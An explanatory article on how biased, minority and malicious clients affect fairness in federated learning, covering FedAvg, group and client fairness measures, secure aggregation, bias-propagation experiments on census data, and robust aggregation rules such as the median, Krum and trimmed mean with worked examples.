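# Biased clients in federated learning without validation data: discarding or down-weighting outlying updates, and relying on an unbiased majority

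## Federated learning, biased clients and a server without test data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without copying the data to a central place. The clients may be millions of phones, or a handful of hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a server, which combines the results into a global model and returns it for further training. For example, a phone keyboard can learn to predict the next word from messages that never leave the phones, and banks can build a shared credit model without showing one another their customers' files.

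Federated learning is appealing because the server never sees the clients' data, but this also prevents it from checking the data for bias. Loan records, for instance, may date from years when loan officers turned women away. A *biased client* is one whose data or training pushes the global model to treat demographic groups unequally, whether or not anyone intends it. Because all clients share the model, the bias can reach all of them. The server could measure the bias with a clean, labelled test set, but often it has none. It can still compare the clients' updates with one another and discard or down-weight outliers. This works only if most clients are unbiased and the unbiased ones resemble each other, and there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

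### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts the current model to them, which means sending a long list of numbers, the parameters. Each of these clients makes one or more passes over its own records and adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce its loss, a number for how far the model's predictions miss the correct answers. The client then sends back its *update*: the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of records, and adds the average to the global model:

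$$w_{t+1} \;=\; w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,u_k \;=\; \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $u_k$ is the client's update, $n_k$ is the number of records it holds, and $n$ is the total number of records across participating clients.

Suppose three banks train a credit model, and one of its parameters, the weight on how long an applicant has held their current job, is 0.50.

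| | Records | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 600 | 0.6 | +0.06 | +0.036 |
| Bank 2 | 300 | 0.3 | +0.08 | +0.024 |
| Bank 3 | 100 | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | +0.030 |

The parameter moves to 0.53. Without Bank 3 it would have moved to about 0.57, so Bank 3, with a tenth of the records, cancelled half of what the other two banks contributed. If the server had weighted every bank equally, the parameter would have fallen to about 0.45.

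Bank 3 has sent an *outlying update*, one that lies far from most of the others. Such an update is easy to see when the model has one parameter. A real model has thousands, millions or more, so the server has to choose a measure of how much two updates differ, such as the straight-line distance or the angle between them.

If every client's records were a random draw from one common pool, honest updates would differ only by chance, and an update far from the rest would be suspicious. McMahan and colleagues did not expect this to hold, because a phone's data reflect one person's habits, and a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over everybody's records. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) or *heterogeneous*. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg coped with heterogeneous data and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than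 a baseline in which clients send a gradient after every step. Their experiments, on images and text, measured accuracy and communication but did not examine demographic groups.

### Two measures of group fairness, and one of client fairness

To say that a model treats groups unequally, one needs a measure. Take a credit model's decisions on 200 applicants, together with the truth about who would repay:

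| | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 31 | 28 |

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups. The model approves 57% of the men and 31% of the women, a gap of 0.26.

*Equal opportunity* looks only at the applicants who would repay, and requires that the model approve the same share of them in each group. That share is the true positive rate. For men it is 54/60 = 0.90, for women 28/40 = 0.70, so the *equal opportunity difference* (EOD) is 0.20. Zero would be fair. Writing $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for somebody who would repay and $S$ for the group,

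$$\mathrm{EOD} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=\text{men},\,Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=\text{women},\,Y=1)$$

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the second measure because of two objections to parity, which the table can illustrate. First, a perfect model would approve exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay, so its EOD would be zero, but it would fail parity by 0.20. Second, a model could satisfy parity exactly by approving 40 of the men who would repay and 40 women picked at random, even though only about 16 of those women would repay and the EOD would be about 0.27.

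Parity still has an advantage over equal opportunity, which relies on the "would repay" column and inherits the bias if that column comes from biased records. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, note that critics fault parity for ignoring individual merit, but still consider it valuable when the aim is equal representation or the correction of systemic bias.

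Both measures compare groups of people. Much of the federated literature compares clients instead. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call one model fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across devices, and they mainly use the variance of test accuracy to measure this. To get there they change what training minimises. In place of the weighted sum of the clients' losses $F_k$, their method, q-FFL, minimises

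$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k^{\,q+1}$$

where $p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight. At $q=0$ this is the usual objective; the larger $q$ is, the more the clients with high losses count. Across their datasets the method cut the variance of accuracy by 45% on average and left mean accuracy where it was.

*Client fairness* in this sense can be perfect while group fairness fails. Suppose that each of the three banks has 200 applicants and that the model's decisions at every bank are exactly those in the table above. At each bank, the model wrongly rejects 6 men and 12 women and wrongly approves 3 of each, so it makes 24 errors in 200 decisions and is 88% accurate. The variance between banks is zero, but the EOD is 0.20 at every bank. Comparing the banks cannot reveal this unfairness because it is the same at each one. Group fairness can also hold while client fairness fails. A model that finds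 95% of both the men and the women who would repay at Bank 1, but only 60% of both at Bank 2, has an EOD of zero at each bank and serves Bank 2's customers badly.

The two notions overlap only when clients correspond to groups. Li and colleagues point out that if devices cluster by some attribute, their criterion becomes a relaxed form of equal accuracy between those groups. Banks and hospitals seldom correspond to groups in this way, and Salazar and colleagues caution that a single client will often hold records from several groups.

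### Three clients that send the same update

Return to Bank 3 and its −0.30. At least three quite different stories would produce that number.

Bank 3 may be a biased client. Perhaps its officers used to refuse applicants who worked part-time, most of them women, however long they had held their jobs, and the bank recorded the refusals as bad risks, so a long time in one job counts for little in its records. Client data can become biased without bad intent. *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a critical review of 121 papers by Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, describes three ways this can happen: the records reflect past injustice, they leave out part of the population, or somebody chose a poor way of measuring features or outcomes.

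Bank 3 may instead lend to seasonal farm workers, who change employer every few months but repay as reliably as other borrowers, so for them time in the job really doesn't predict repayment. Such a bank is a *minority client*, an honest client whose data legitimately differ from those of most clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, warns of a "long tail of users" whose updates a server may mistake for noise.

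Alternatively, somebody at Bank 3 may have made the number up. Security researchers call a client *malicious*, or *Byzantine*, if it may send any values at all to do harm. According to the same survey, an attacker who can inspect the model or the honest updates may be able to give a false update the same size and spread as the genuine ones, so that it doesn't stand out.

The server receives −0.30 in all three cases, but the right response differs. It should reject the malicious update and keep the one from the farm workers' bank, which has information the others lack. From the biased bank's update, it would ideally keep what was learned from the records about credit and remove what was learned about women, which it cannot do by accepting or rejecting the whole update. The types can also overlap. A bank for farm workers may have prejudiced records, and an attacker may target fairness. *Fairis*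 (2026) concerns "fairness poisoning", in which the attacker makes the model less fair while keeping its accuracy close to normal.

Experiments seldom include real examples of any of this. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested a fairness method on data from the field where it would be used. Most split a standard dataset into artificial clients and used a rare class to represent disadvantaged people. The "minority client" in a typical experiment is therefore a product of how the researchers divided the data, and how it fares may not predict how an actual rural bank would fare.

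### Fair to whom

Some of the confusion in this literature comes from using "fair" in three senses. It can mean that the model's decisions treat demographic groups alike, as demographic parity and equal opportunity require. It can mean that the model performs about equally well for every client, as Li and colleagues use it. It can also describe the screening of updates, which is fair in this sense if it doesn't exclude honest clients because their updates look unusual.

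If the server mistakes an honest client for an adversary, the client may be excluded from later rounds, lose payments and have its reputation damaged, according to Taik and colleagues. In tests reported in *FUSE* (2026), a filter based on update size rejected between 22% and 36% of the honest submissions with the highest losses, which are the submissions q-FFL is meant to favour.

A single decision can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another. If Bank 3 has prejudiced records, dropping it may narrow the gap between men and women but leave the bank's own customers with a model that wasn't fitted to them. If Bank 3 is the farm workers' bank, dropping it is immediately unfair to the client and soon unfair in performance, because the model then relies more on time in the job. If most of the farm workers belong to one ethnic group, dropping the bank also produces group unfairness,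 even though the server did it for safety.

Some authors use "fair" in another sense, to mean rewarding clients in proportion to what they contribute. Taik and colleagues object that such schemes mostly protect the system and penalise clients whose data simply differ from the majority's.

### Why the server cannot just test the updates

The natural remedy is to test each update by adding it to the global model and measuring how accuracy and the EOD change on trusted records. The server needs a *trusted dataset*, also called validation or root data, to do this. The dataset must have correct labels and, for the EOD, record each person's group. There are several obstacles to this approach.

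Privacy is the most obvious reason the server has no test data. The clients joined on the understanding that their records would stay where they are, and sometimes the law requires it. In the United States, separate laws restrict the sharing of patient and student records. Salazar and colleagues describe a compromise in which every client contributes a small sample that matches its own data's demographics, though they list the privacy of those samples as an unsolved problem.

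The server might use data from elsewhere, but such data tends to differ from the clients' own. McMahan and colleagues, arguing for training on phones, noted that people do not write text messages in the language of Wikipedia. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) calls it "often unrealistic" to assume that a server's dataset shares a distribution with the clients' data, since the server has so little insight into what the clients hold. Even a good sample goes out of date. In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) give the example of hospitals from a new region joining a federation, with different patients from those already there. If the test set is outdated or unrepresentative, the server will mark down the farm workers' bank for being right about people the test set omits.

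Information about users' groups may also be missing. A phone keyboard does not record its user's race, and in many places several people share one phone, so its data can come from more than one group. The 2019 survey treats measuring unfairness without such information as an open research problem. Existing methods that work without it mostly aim at good performance for the worst-off individuals, which is a different goal from closing a gap between known groups.

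The cost of labelled data matters more than it may seem, because the EOD uses only the applicants who would repay. If a server had 500 carefully labelled applicants, a tenth of them from the group at issue, and 40% of that group would repay, the group's true positive rate would be based on 20 people. With a real rate of 0.70, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.20 either way, as large as the gap between men and women in the table above. Detecting whether one update among hundreds made the EOD slightly worse requires a far larger sample from every group.

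### When the server cannot see the updates either

In some systems the server can't see individual updates, so it can't notice an outlier such as −0.30. Updates leak information about the data they were computed from. For example, if a model has a parameter for every word, the parameters that changed can reveal which words a user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol designed to prevent this by giving the server only the sum of the updates.

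The core of it is simple enough to do by hand. Multiply each bank's update by its number of records, which gives 36, 24 and −30. Each pair of banks now agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds and the other subtracts. Say the numbers are 50 for Banks 1 and 2, 17 for Banks 1 and 3, and 71 for Banks 2 and 3. Then

- Bank 1 sends 36 + 50 + 17 = 103
- Bank 2 sends 24 − 50 + 71 = 45
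- Bank 3 sends −30 − 17 − 71 = −118

The sum is 30, because the secrets cancel. Dividing by the 1,000 records gives +0.030, the same result as FedAvg, and each message on its own reveals nothing. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like a clock, so that every message looks uniformly random. Phones often drop out of rounds, which would leave some secrets uncancelled, so the full version also shares pieces of each secret among the other users so that it can be recovered. It tolerates the loss of up to a third of the users and uses 1.73 times the normal data traffic with about a thousand users and a million parameters.

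Hiding individual updates is excellent for privacy, but it prevents the server from identifying and discarding an outlier such as Bank 3's. Medians and similar rules need more than a sum, and cryptographic methods only partly solve this problem. According to Choi and colleagues, methods in which clients prove facts about a hidden update can handle simple checks, such as a limit on its size, while a more flexible scheme needs public data to set its thresholds. Their own system uses clients' private data to test other clients' models under encryption, without a public test set. It relies on the other participants instead, assuming that fewer than half of the machines doing the encrypted computation are corrupt and that only a small share of the clients are, such as 10%.

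### Trusting the majority

A server without trusted data can still check whether an update agrees with the rest. Treating agreement as a sign of soundness relies on the *unbiased-majority assumption*, that more than half of the clients are unbiased. Methods that compare distances also assume that biased updates lie away from the honest ones and that honest updates lie near each other. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. *FLARE* (2025) criticises robust rules for assuming that bad updates are statistical outliers, which may penalise benign clients with rare data. *GuardFed* (2025) finds that similarity between updates is a reliable guide only when clients' data are alike. The effect of losing the unbiased majority appears in a comparison on law-school records in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026), where one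 aggregation rule's parity gap rose from 0.06 to 0.49 as the share of unreliable clients went from 40% to 60%.

Researchers who work on robust aggregation accept both premises and discard or down-weight distant updates. Others ignore distance and weight each client by a fairness score, as *Fairis* does. Some would keep outlying clients and either limit their influence or give them more weight where the model performs poorly for them. Others argue that the server needs reference data of its own, either a small trusted dataset that it collects or, as *When the Server Steps In* proposes, one synthesised from early versions of the global model. Some would replace the single global model with separate models for clients whose data differ.

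## How a few biased clients affect everyone's model

These proposals all assume that a biased client harms the others. But in a federation of 51 equally large clients, each update has a weight of about 2%, so averaging could dilute one client's bias until it had little effect. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) tested whether this happens. On one of the paper's tasks, predicting income, most clients ended up with a more biased model than they would have trained alone. The most biased clients contributed most to this increase, although no client was trying to do harm.

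### Training alone, together and on pooled records

The 51 clients represented the fifty US states and Puerto Rico. Each held 1,000 census records for training and 2,000 for testing, and trained a small neural network to predict one of three things about a person: whether they earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance, or had a job. Chang and Shokri added no bias to these records, so the differences between states come from the census itself. They also used CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, which they divided randomly among clients for the task of telling young faces from older ones.

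They trained models in three ways. In *standalone* training, each client uses only its own records, and they measured the client's bias by how unfair the resulting model was. In *centralised* training, one model is trained on all the clients' records, pooled in one place. The third way is FedAvg, with every client taking part in every round. Comparing FedAvg with standalone training shows what a client gains or loses by joining. Centralised training uses the same records as FedAvg, so any difference between those two beyond chance must come from the training procedure.

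Their main measure, *equalised odds*, extends equal opportunity. It compares the groups' true positive rates and also their false positive rates (the share of people who should have got a "no" but got a "yes"), and takes the larger of the two gaps. In the credit table of the previous section, the model wrongly approved 3 of the 40 men who would not repay and 3 of the 60 women, or 7.5% and 5%. That gap is only 0.025, so the equalised-odds gap is the 0.20 between the true positive rates. Chang and Shokri computed the gap on each client's own test records and averaged it over the clients:

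| Task and attribute | Standalone | Centralised | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| CelebA (age), sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

The figures for race tend to be high because the measure is the largest difference between any two of nine groups, and some of those groups have very few members in many states.

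FedAvg made the models more accurate on every task. On income, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.5%, almost matching the 78.7% of centralised training. A client that looked only at accuracy would have seen a reason to join, even though the gap between the sexes grew by about a third. But on health insurance and employment, joining narrowed every gap by between 29% and 37%.

According to the paper's abstract, bias is higher under federated learning than under centralised training, but the table only partly supports this. The difference is clear for CelebA. For income and sex, it is 0.021, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.030 across the five centralised runs. On health insurance and employment, FedAvg did as well as centralised training or slightly better. More than half of the rise on income (0.031 out of 0.052) also appeared under centralised training.

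Switching to another federated algorithm didn't help much. Four alternatives to FedAvg produced income gaps between the sexes of 0.199 to 0.203. A fifth, Scaffold, reduced the gap to 0.099, but its accuracy of 69.5% was lower than clients achieved alone.

### Who gains and who loses

The effect on fairness varied between clients much more than the averages show. On the income task, nearly all clients gained accuracy, and by similar amounts. Most got a wider gap between the sexes, but the clients with the most biased standalone models received a fairer model than their own, while the least biased clients received a less fair one. A client's standalone gap correlated strongly with its gain in fairness.

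That correlation arises partly from how Chang and Shokri define the gain, which is the standalone gap minus the federated gap. Suppose the shared model had a gap of 0.20 in every state. A state whose own model had a gap of 0.30 would have a gain of 0.10, and a state whose own model had a gap of 0.05 would have a gain of −0.15, regardless of which clients caused the shared model's gap. The correlation therefore shows which states are worse off sharing a model, but not which clients are responsible.

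To trace responsibility, they calculated the influence of each client $i$ on each other client $j$:

$$I_{i,j}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Delta(\theta_{t,-i},D_j)-\Delta(\theta_t,D_j)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(\theta,D_j)$ is the fairness gap of model $\theta$ on client $j$'s records, $\theta_t$ is the global model after round $t$, and $\theta_{t,-i}$ is what the average would have been without client $i$'s update. If client $j$'s gap is 0.200 with client $i$'s update and would be 0.199 without it, that round contributes −0.001 to the total. A negative total means client $i$ made the model less fair for client $j$.

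The more biased a client was, the more negative its average influence was, and the least biased clients had a positive influence. Both effects accumulated throughout training. Within a single round, local training at the least biased client narrowed the gap and averaging widened it again, while the reverse happened at the most biased client.

This is better evidence about cause than the correlation. But the score only measures the effect of leaving a client out of a single round's average, after that client has already helped shape the model in earlier rounds. It shows that biased clients make the model less fair, but not how fair the final model would have been if they had never joined. The relationship also holds across the whole range of clients, so the "few biased clients" are the most extreme cases rather than a separate group.

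### 104 parameters out of 1,792

Sex was one of the inputs in the census experiments. Chang and Shokri used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and found that being male raised the income prediction and being female lowered it. The other inputs contributed about equally for both sexes. The federated model relied on sex less than the most biased client's standalone model did, but more than the centralised model did.

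The first layer of a neural network multiplies each input by a set of parameters. In the income model 104 of 1,792 parameters, about 6%, applied directly to sex. Training at the most biased client made these parameters larger relative to the rest of the layer, training at the least biased client made them smaller, and averaging passed the result on to everyone. The researchers then took the finished federated model and multiplied only these parameters by a constant:

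| Multiplied by | Equalised-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.198 | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 67% |

Scaling the other parameters in the first layer barely changed the gap. The experiment changed the model directly, so it is convincing evidence that the unfairness depended on these 104 parameters.

Bias may not always be confined to a few identifiable parameters. Chang and Shokri knew where to look because sex had its own parameters. If a lender is barred from using sex or race as an input, its model has no such parameters, but it can still discriminate through correlated inputs, such as a postcode that stands in for race. Chang and Shokri leave the question of which parameters matter in that case to future work.

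### How much of the blame belongs to biased clients

A remedy applied before local training provides some of the best evidence that the trouble starts there. Each client weighted its records by sex and outcome, so that combinations rarer than expected by chance, such as women with high incomes, counted for more. The income gap between the sexes in the federated model fell from 0.198 to 0.045, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.1%. The race gap stayed at about 0.52 because the weights didn't account for race. However, all 51 clients reweighted their records, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the most biased few.

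On CelebA, the gap rose from 0.219 to 0.264 even when photographs were assigned to clients at random, which should leave no client systematically more biased than another. Biased clients therefore can't explain the rise, and the federated procedure itself seems to have contributed to it. When Chang and Shokri gave some clients more photographs of older women than others, the more biased clients again gained and the less biased ones lost.

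They also trained a model on images of skin lesions from four medical centres. FedAvg widened the difference in accuracy between the sexes at all four, from 0.06 to 0.13 at one. But accuracy itself fell at all four, from 72% to 54% at one, so the results are weak evidence about the spread of bias.

Taik and colleagues point out that aggregation favours dominant clients and that servers ignore updates that arrive after a deadline. Neither effect could have contributed to the census results, because every state had the same number of records and took part in every round. In a real federation, a biased client with a fifth of all the records could do far more damage than one with a fifty-first.

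### Later tests

The closest follow-up reuses census records from the same 51 places. In *FeDa4Fair*, Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025) found that FedAvg raised the disparity by sex and by race for most clients, compared with models the clients trained alone. This agrees with the earlier income result. But they had first removed records until every client was noticeably biased, 22 mainly by sex and 29 mainly by race. The experiment can therefore show that the shared model is worse than the local ones, but not that a few biased clients make it worse for an unbiased majority.

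Two fairness methods aimed at the gap between the sexes each narrowed it for every client. The race gap was also smaller than under plain FedAvg, but for most clients it was still wider than in their own models.

In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) removed sex, marital status and race from the model's inputs, as many real lenders must. Their 20 clients were states with up to 20,000 training records each, which they altered so that half were biased by sex and half by marital status. Most clients reduced disparity more by training a model and correcting it for bias on their own than by joining a federation with a built-in fairness method. More clients gained accuracy from joining than gained fairness. The researchers did not run plain FedAvg, so it remains unclear how much bias spreads without a fairness method when sex is not an input.

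Clients can also spread bias deliberately. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) raised bias by up to 90% with one malicious client.

*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compared three federated models with a centralised one at two hospital centres and found similar patterns of performance across sex, race and age. All four models served some groups worse than others, but federated training did not noticeably change which groups those were. Two centres are too few to show much about how bias spreads through a large network.

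### Why averaging can do worse than pooling

One explanation is that each client can correct only the unfairness that appears in its own data. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to Bank A, which approves 75% of each group, while 20 men and 80 women apply to Bank B, which approves 25% of each. Each bank has a demographic-parity gap of zero, but together they approve 65 of the 100 men and 35 of the 100 women. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of measures, unfairness in the whole population has an upper limit that depends on both local unfairness and how much the clients' data differ, and that it is not a simple average of the local values.

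Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, studied clients that each enforce parity on their own records while FedAvg averages their models. They proved that when the proportions of the two groups differ from client to client, centralised training can reach perfect parity where FedAvg cannot, for some data distributions but not others.

That would fit the mixed results in the first table. Chang and Shokri report that each group's share differed between states in the income data but was much more similar in the health and employment data, where joining helped. *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) also attributes unfairness in federated models to heterogeneous data. The fit is imperfect because the theorem concerns clients that enforce fairness, which the census clients did not, and because the gap also grew on the randomly divided photographs.

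*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that opposite biases may not cancel out, because clients with biases in different directions send conflicting updates, and the combined model can be more biased than any of them. A model can also look fair overall while being biased at individual clients. In *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning*, Makhija, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that favours younger patients at one hospital and older patients at another, and so looks fair when the results are added together. In their three-client experiment, one client's parity gap widened when it received the averaged model. They propose that each client add a fairness term to its local training and copy only part of the global model, keeping its own final layer, which makes the prediction.

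## The case for following the majority: discard or down-weight distant updates

Makhija and colleagues' remedy requires clients to train in a new way, and a prejudiced bank may have little reason to agree. *Robust aggregation* changes only the server's formula, replacing the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of clients can move the result. Security researchers developed these rules to counter malicious clients, but the rules depend only on where an update lies, regardless of the cause, so they could also work against biased clients.

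With this approach, the server needs no trusted dataset. It also needs no record of anyone's sex or race, because it compares only model parameters. Under the basic rules, clients train and report as they do under FedAvg.

There are also proofs that following the majority limits the influence of biased clients. In the simplest, fewer than half of the clients are biased, and the server takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The median can lie above every unbiased client's value only if at least half of all the values do, and there are too few biased clients to supply that many. The same argument applies at the lower end, so the median always stays within the range of the unbiased clients' values. An average can leave that range, because a single client can move it anywhere by sending a large enough number.

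Chang and Shokri traced the income model's unfairness to 104 parameters that applied directly to sex. If most clients sent small values for those parameters, taking the median would keep them small, and the server wouldn't need to know which parameters they were. Because the server would take the median of each parameter separately, it could also limit the influence of a prejudiced bank's values for sex while still using what the bank's records show about debt or income.

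### Six rules

Below, $m$ is the number of clients, $u_k$ is the update from client $k$, $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean length, and $f$ is the largest number of bad clients assumed.

The most direct rule is a *threshold filter*. The server computes the average update $\bar u$, measures each client's distance from it, $d_k=\|u_k-\bar u\|$, and discards clients whose distance is out of line with the rest. Quartiles can supply the cut-offs. A quarter of the distances lie below the first quartile $Q_1$ and a quarter above the third quartile $Q_3$. In the usual version the server keeps client $k$ only if

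$$Q_1-1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\;\le\; d_k\;\le\; Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

and averages the updates that remain. The filter assumes that the average is a sound reference point. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, warns that colluding clients can drag the average towards themselves, and suggests measuring from a median instead. Isik-Polat, Polat and Kocyigit (2021), in *ARFED*, measure from the global model that the server sent out at the start of the round, which no client can alter during that round. They compute a separate distance for each layer of the neural network and discard a client that falls outside the limits in any layer. Their reason for judging updates whole is that a network's parameters depend on one another, so picking values one by one can mislead.

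*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares clients with each other. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours, a set written $N_k$ here:

$$s(k)=\sum_{j\in N_k}\|u_k-u_j\|^2$$

Krum adopts the single update with the lowest score and discards the others for that round. It assumes that honest updates are close together and that $m>2f+2$. The second assumption means a bad update can't get a low score just by being near other bad updates, because at least two of the neighbours used to compute its score must be honest.

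Yin and colleagues proposed two rules in 2018 that handle each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for every parameter:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\mathrm{med}(u_1,\dots,u_m)$$

The *trimmed mean* sorts the values for a parameter, removes a fraction $\beta$ of them from each end, and averages the set $R$ that is left:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m}\sum_{k\in R}u_k$$

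To be safe, the server must set $\beta$ to at least the share of bad clients, and it has to guess that share. With the median, the server doesn't have to guess as long as a majority of clients are good.

The *geometric median* treats each update as a single point and finds the place with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_{k}\|u_k-z\|$$

Minimizing the squared distances would give the ordinary average. Without the square, a distant update pulls no harder than a near one. The Weiszfeld algorithm finds the point by repeated averaging, weighting each client's update by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate, so an update twice as far away counts half as much. In the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) credit a method of this kind with withstanding severe corruption without revealing individual updates.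 The updates can stay hidden because every step is only a weighted sum, which secure aggregation can compute. The method requires several exchanges per round and relies on each client to compute its own weight honestly.

Finally, *norm clipping* shrinks any update longer than a limit $C$ and leaves its direction alone:

$$\tilde u_k=u_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|u_k\|}\right)$$

It assumes that the harm comes from an update's size.

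The threshold filter, Krum and the trimmed mean discard values, while the geometric median and clipping down-weight them. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value of each parameter, but different clients usually supply that value for different parameters, so few clients lose all influence.

### Five banks and one sensitive attribute

Suppose five banks with equal numbers of records train a credit model, and one of its parameters is the weight on an applicant's sex. The weight starts at 0, and the banks send 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The first three are unbiased or close to it, and the last two are biased.

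| Rule | Result | Effect on the biased banks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.37 | Both count in full |
| Filter: drop values more than 0.5 from the median | 0.05 | Discards both |
| Krum, expecting one bad client | 0.05 | Discards both, and two unbiased banks |
| Median | 0.10 | Discards both values |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.32 | Discards 0.9, keeps 0.8 |
| Geometric median | 0.10 | Down-weights both |
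| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.11 | Counts each as 0.2 |

With a single parameter, the geometric median and the ordinary median coincide.

Most of the rules bring the weight close to the unbiased banks' values. The trimmed mean barely improves on the plain average because it removes only one of the two biased values, which lie at the same end. Trimming two values from each end would leave 0.1. Krum gives a good answer here, but its proof doesn't cover this case because it requires at least seven clients when two are bad.

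The quartile cut-offs perform worst. The banks' distances from the average are 0.37, 0.32, 0.27, 0.43 and 0.53, so the filter accepts anything between 0.155 and 0.595 and discards no banks. Measuring from the median doesn't help either. When more than a quarter of the clients are biased, the upper quartile is a biased client's distance, and the limit rises enough to include them. A more robust measure is the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median of the distances from the median. Here those distances are 0.1, 0.05, 0, 0.7 and 0.8, so the MAD is 0.1. Statisticians usually multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. A cut-off at 2.5 times the result is 0.37, which removes both biased banks.

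All of these results depend on three of the five banks being unbiased.

### How the rules do against attackers

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with deliberate attacks. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, 1,000 clients trained a model to classify handwritten digits, with ten chosen at random in each round. A single malicious client that tried to make the model classify 4 as 7 had little effect, even without a defence. When 20% of the clients colluded, the filter based on distance from the average gave the worst protection, while the median and Krum both worked well. At 40%, the filter and the median both did badly. Krum did best, with results close to those of a defence that tested every update on trusted data, and it needed much less computation than that defence.

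The small number of clients per round is a likely reason the median failed at 40%, even though it should tolerate anything under half. If a server draws ten clients from a pool that is 40% malicious, attackers will make up at least half of them in about 37% of rounds. An honest majority among all clients is therefore not enough, because the median is computed only from the clients in each round.

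Isik-Polat and colleagues tested 100 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The photographs were spread evenly across the clients, and 20% of the clients colluded to mislabel theirs. Accuracy was 66% under FedAvg, 73% under both the median and the trimmed mean, and 77% under ARFED, compared with 79% under FedAvg without an attack. ARFED therefore recovered most of the loss, although its quartile cut-offs would have been less reliable if more than a quarter of the clients had been attackers.

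When the server checks for outliers also matters. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) reports that outlying clients stand out most in the earliest rounds. A client with all its labels flipped diverged clearly in the second round, but the difference faded as FedAvg kept sending every client the same model. The right cut-off also varied between datasets, which makes it hard to tune on a server that has no data. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) combines two screening tests with a trimmed mean, using fixed settings for all three without testing how much the results depend on them. One of the screening tests also needs validation data, so the method loses the main advantage of following the majority.

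### When honest clients differ

These rules can do harm when honest clients differ for good reasons. Isik-Polat and colleagues measured this by running the rules with no attackers at all. They first gave each client an even mix of categories, then only two of the ten categories (five for CIFAR-10). The figures are the lowest test accuracies over the last ten rounds:

| Dataset and split | FedAvg | Median | ARFED |
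|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Digits, uneven | 96.4% | 80.7% | 96.2% |
| Clothing, even | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Clothing, uneven | 86.8% | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| Photographs, even | 78.9% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Photographs, uneven | 77.5% | 64.3% | 77.8% |

Using the median barely reduces accuracy when data is distributed evenly across clients, but reduces it by 8 to 16 percentage points when the data is uneven, although every client is honest. ARFED avoids most of this loss, except on the clothing images.

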